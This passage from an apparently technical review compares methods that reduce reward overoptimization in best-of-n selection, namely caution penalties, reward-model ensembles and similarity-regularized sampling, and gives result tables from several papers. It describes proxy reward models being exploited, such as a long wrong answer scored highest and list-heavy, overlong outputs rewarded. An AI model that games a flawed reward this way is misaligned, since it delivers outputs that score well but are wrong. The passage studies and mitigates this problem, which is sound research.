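The theorem's assumption about training data also differs from the experiments, where the predictor learned from the reference model's responses. If the linear predictor learned from the same distribution as the candidates, it would learn the irrelevant directions too, and the penalty would be zero for every response. The proof also needs the relevant and irrelevant parts of a response to be uncorrelated, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. The right γ depends on how much weight the proxy gives to irrelevant directions, which a user wouldn't know.

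### Results on three benchmarks

Yu, Wu and Block used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the reference model and OASST as the reward model, with n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K training problems, then tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

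| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both combined | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score did 9.6 points better than best-of-n at n = 512, but only 3.3 points better when each used its best n. Most of the 9.6-point advantage therefore comes from protection against a badly chosen n. Some decline remained in every row, although the paper's text describes the combined score on GSM8K as improving throughout.

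On the other two benchmarks, combining the proxy reward with the penalty made selection worse, so a user with labels from these tasks would have done better to use the penalty alone. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score still lost 7.5 points after its peak.

The penalty's weight has a large effect. The next table shows a separate set of GSM8K results. A share of 0 uses only the proxy reward, and a share of 1 uses only the penalty. The last column replaces the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, as in random network distillation, a later version of the curiosity technique.

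| Share of the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 | Accuracy at n = 512, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Any penalty share from 0.6 to 1 removes most of the fall on GSM8K, but a share of 0.2 barely helps. The paper's appendix gives the share used in the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main results fit 0.8, at which the penalty counts four times as much as the proxy reward. The best share differs between tasks, so choosing it requires labelled responses from the same task. One can compute the exact curve V̂(n) from the adjusted scores for each share, then choose the share and n together.

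The paper's examples suggest that much of the benefit comes from formatting. The prompt told the model to put its final answer after the characters "####". For one problem, OASST gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long, wrong answer that ignored this instruction, and the combined score moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the combined score raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. The accuracy of 1.7% on BigBench-Hard also suggests that answers were missing or unreadable, because many of the benchmark's questions have only a few possible answers and guessing would be more accurate than that. A simple format check might therefore achieve part of the same gain with very little computation.

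In another comparison on GSM8K, caution reduced the fall in true reward more than chi-squared selection, soft best-of-n or Best-of-Poisson did. Combining caution with any of these methods gave about the same stability as caution alone.

All of these results use OASST, an old reward model, and newer ones may make fewer errors for caution to correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its two models based on Llama 3.1 8B gained more from a larger n than any other reward model tested. Gui and colleagues found no supported fall in accuracy on GSM8K up to n = 256 with three models from the same series. A reward model of this kind would be a harder test for caution, because a penalty can also lower accuracy by rejecting good responses.

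### Ensembles of reward models

An earlier approach estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining them:

- The mean of the scores.
- The worst case, which is the lowest score any model gives.
- The mean minus a weight times the variance of the scores.

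Suppose three reward models give draw 3 the scores 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3, and draw 4 the scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The means are 0.8 and 0.6, as before. The lowest scores are 0.4 and 0.5, the same as the adjusted scores in the first table, so the worst-case rule selects draw 4. The variances are 0.14 and 0.007, so the variance penalty selects draw 4 only if its weight exceeds 1.5. The worst-case rule has no weight to tune, whereas the weight of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score multiplies the variance by four.

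The worst-case score is a lower bound on the true reward if, for every response, at least one model does not overestimate that reward. Adding models makes this more likely, but training them cannot guarantee it.

In the main experiment, Coste and colleagues used five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. AlpacaRM supplied both the training labels and the true reward, and n went up to 12,500. The true reward did not fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty (with a weight of 0.5), even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. It did fall under the mean with these noisy labels. At the largest n, all three rules improved on the average single model by about 30% without label noise and by up to about 75% with it.

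This is good evidence that ensembles can correct errors that vary with the random seed. The test could not reveal errors that the ensemble had learned from AlpacaRM, because AlpacaRM also judged the results.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not. On Reddit summaries with n = 64 and the largest of the three sizes, a still larger reward model judged how often the selected summary beat an unselected one:

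| Selection by | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with separate pretraining | 90% |

Pretraining the reward models separately helped because their mistakes were then more varied. How the scores were combined mattered less. The mean usually performed best or close to it, while taking the lowest score generally performed worst. Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be on comparable scales, but each model trained on preferences can add its own constant to the scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps scores close to zero.

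Some errors remained in every ensemble. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did. Under it, the share of assistant responses written as lists grew from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries became twice as long. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to responses with these features, so combining their scores could not correct the mistake.

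A short calculation shows the limitation. If each of k models has errors with variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then

error variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

average variance between the models = σ² × (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8 and k = 5, averaging removes only 16% of the error variance, and the variance between the models reflects only a fifth of that error variance. The penalty shrinks as the models share more of their mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also studies what disagreement measures. It cites earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement to decide which responses people should label and did no better than choosing at random.

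Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for the exponentially tilted distribution. As the number of reward models k in the ensemble grows, the true reward obtained by using their mean score approaches what the average reward model that the training process would produce would give. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If that average model equals the true reward, the ensemble's result approaches the one obtained with the true reward itself, but adding models does not remove any bias in the average model. The bound is of little use for small ensembles, because its worst-case constant is very large, about 110,000 for scores up to 1 and an inverse temperature of 5. The paper has no experiments with ensembles.

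Running five reward models also takes five times as much compute per response as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute by giving the members one shared network with a separate final layer for each, and uses the lowest of their scores. But the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members sharing most of their network are likely to share more of their errors.

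### Penalizing distance from the other candidates

Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, need only one reward model. Their rule compares each candidate with the rest of the pool:

adjusted score = proxy reward + weight × average similarity to the candidates

A separate language model converts each response into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The rule is the same as best-of-n when average similarity has zero weight, and it returns the most typical candidate when the weight is very large, a method known as minimum Bayes risk decoding. Jinnai and colleagues prove that average similarity measures how close a response is to the sampled distribution in Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how similar the texts are.

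KL divergence ignores how similar responses are, so it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different. In one paper's tests, a penalty based on KL divergence did not improve on best-of-n in most cases.

The similarity term lowers the scores of unusual responses, whether they are good or bad. If only 2% of answers to a hard problem are correct, correct answers are likely to be unusual, and a large weight on the term makes a common mistake score higher than a correct answer.

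Jinnai and colleagues tested the rule with two language models, three weak reward models and n up to 128, using the Eurus reward model as the true reward. The rule beat both best-of-n and minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings. The best weight ranged from 0.05 to 20 across combinations of dataset and reward model, so it needs tuning. Tuning on as few as 10 development prompts gave a weight close to the best one. With OASST, the chosen weight was always 20, the largest they tried, so the best weight may be higher.

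Comparing every pair of responses takes time proportional to n², and *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method impractical for this reason. Cosine similarity makes the pairwise comparisons unnecessary. If we scale each response's list of numbers to length 1, a candidate's average similarity is the dot product of its list with the average of all the lists, so the total time grows only in proportion to n.

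In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with two more reward models. The table shows how often the regularized rule beat ordinary best-of-128 on Eurus scores, counting each tie as half a win.

| Proxy reward model | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 50.2% | 62.2% | 52.4% |
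| SHP-XL | 49.0% | 57.1% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 50.6% | 52.1% | 52.5% |
| PairRM | 50.7% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

The standard error is at most about 1.8 points, and smaller where the two rules often choose the same response. The two large gains are on harmlessness prompts, where the SHP models' rankings barely correlated with those of Eurus (rank correlations of 0.09 and 0.14). With SHP-Large, a random response beat best-of-128 in 52.7% of comparisons. RM-Mistral-7B's rankings were much closer to those of Eurus (0.60 to 0.75), and the regularized rule gained nothing with that model.

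A much simpler rule did about as well, with win rates from 49.9% to 54.8%. It penalizes short responses by subtracting from a response's score a weight divided by its number of tokens. Part of the gain may arise because Eurus, which is itself a reward model, scores longer responses higher.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested randomized versions of the regularized rules, which come with a guarantee. The version with a KL penalty maximizes the average reward under the worst scoring errors from a specified set. It lost to best-of-128 in all 15 combinations, with win rates between 1.4% and 42.3%, and in 10 of them it did worse than a random response. They suggest, but did not check, that the real errors may have been outside the set. They also warn that planning for the worst case makes selection too cautious when the proxy reward is already close to the true one.
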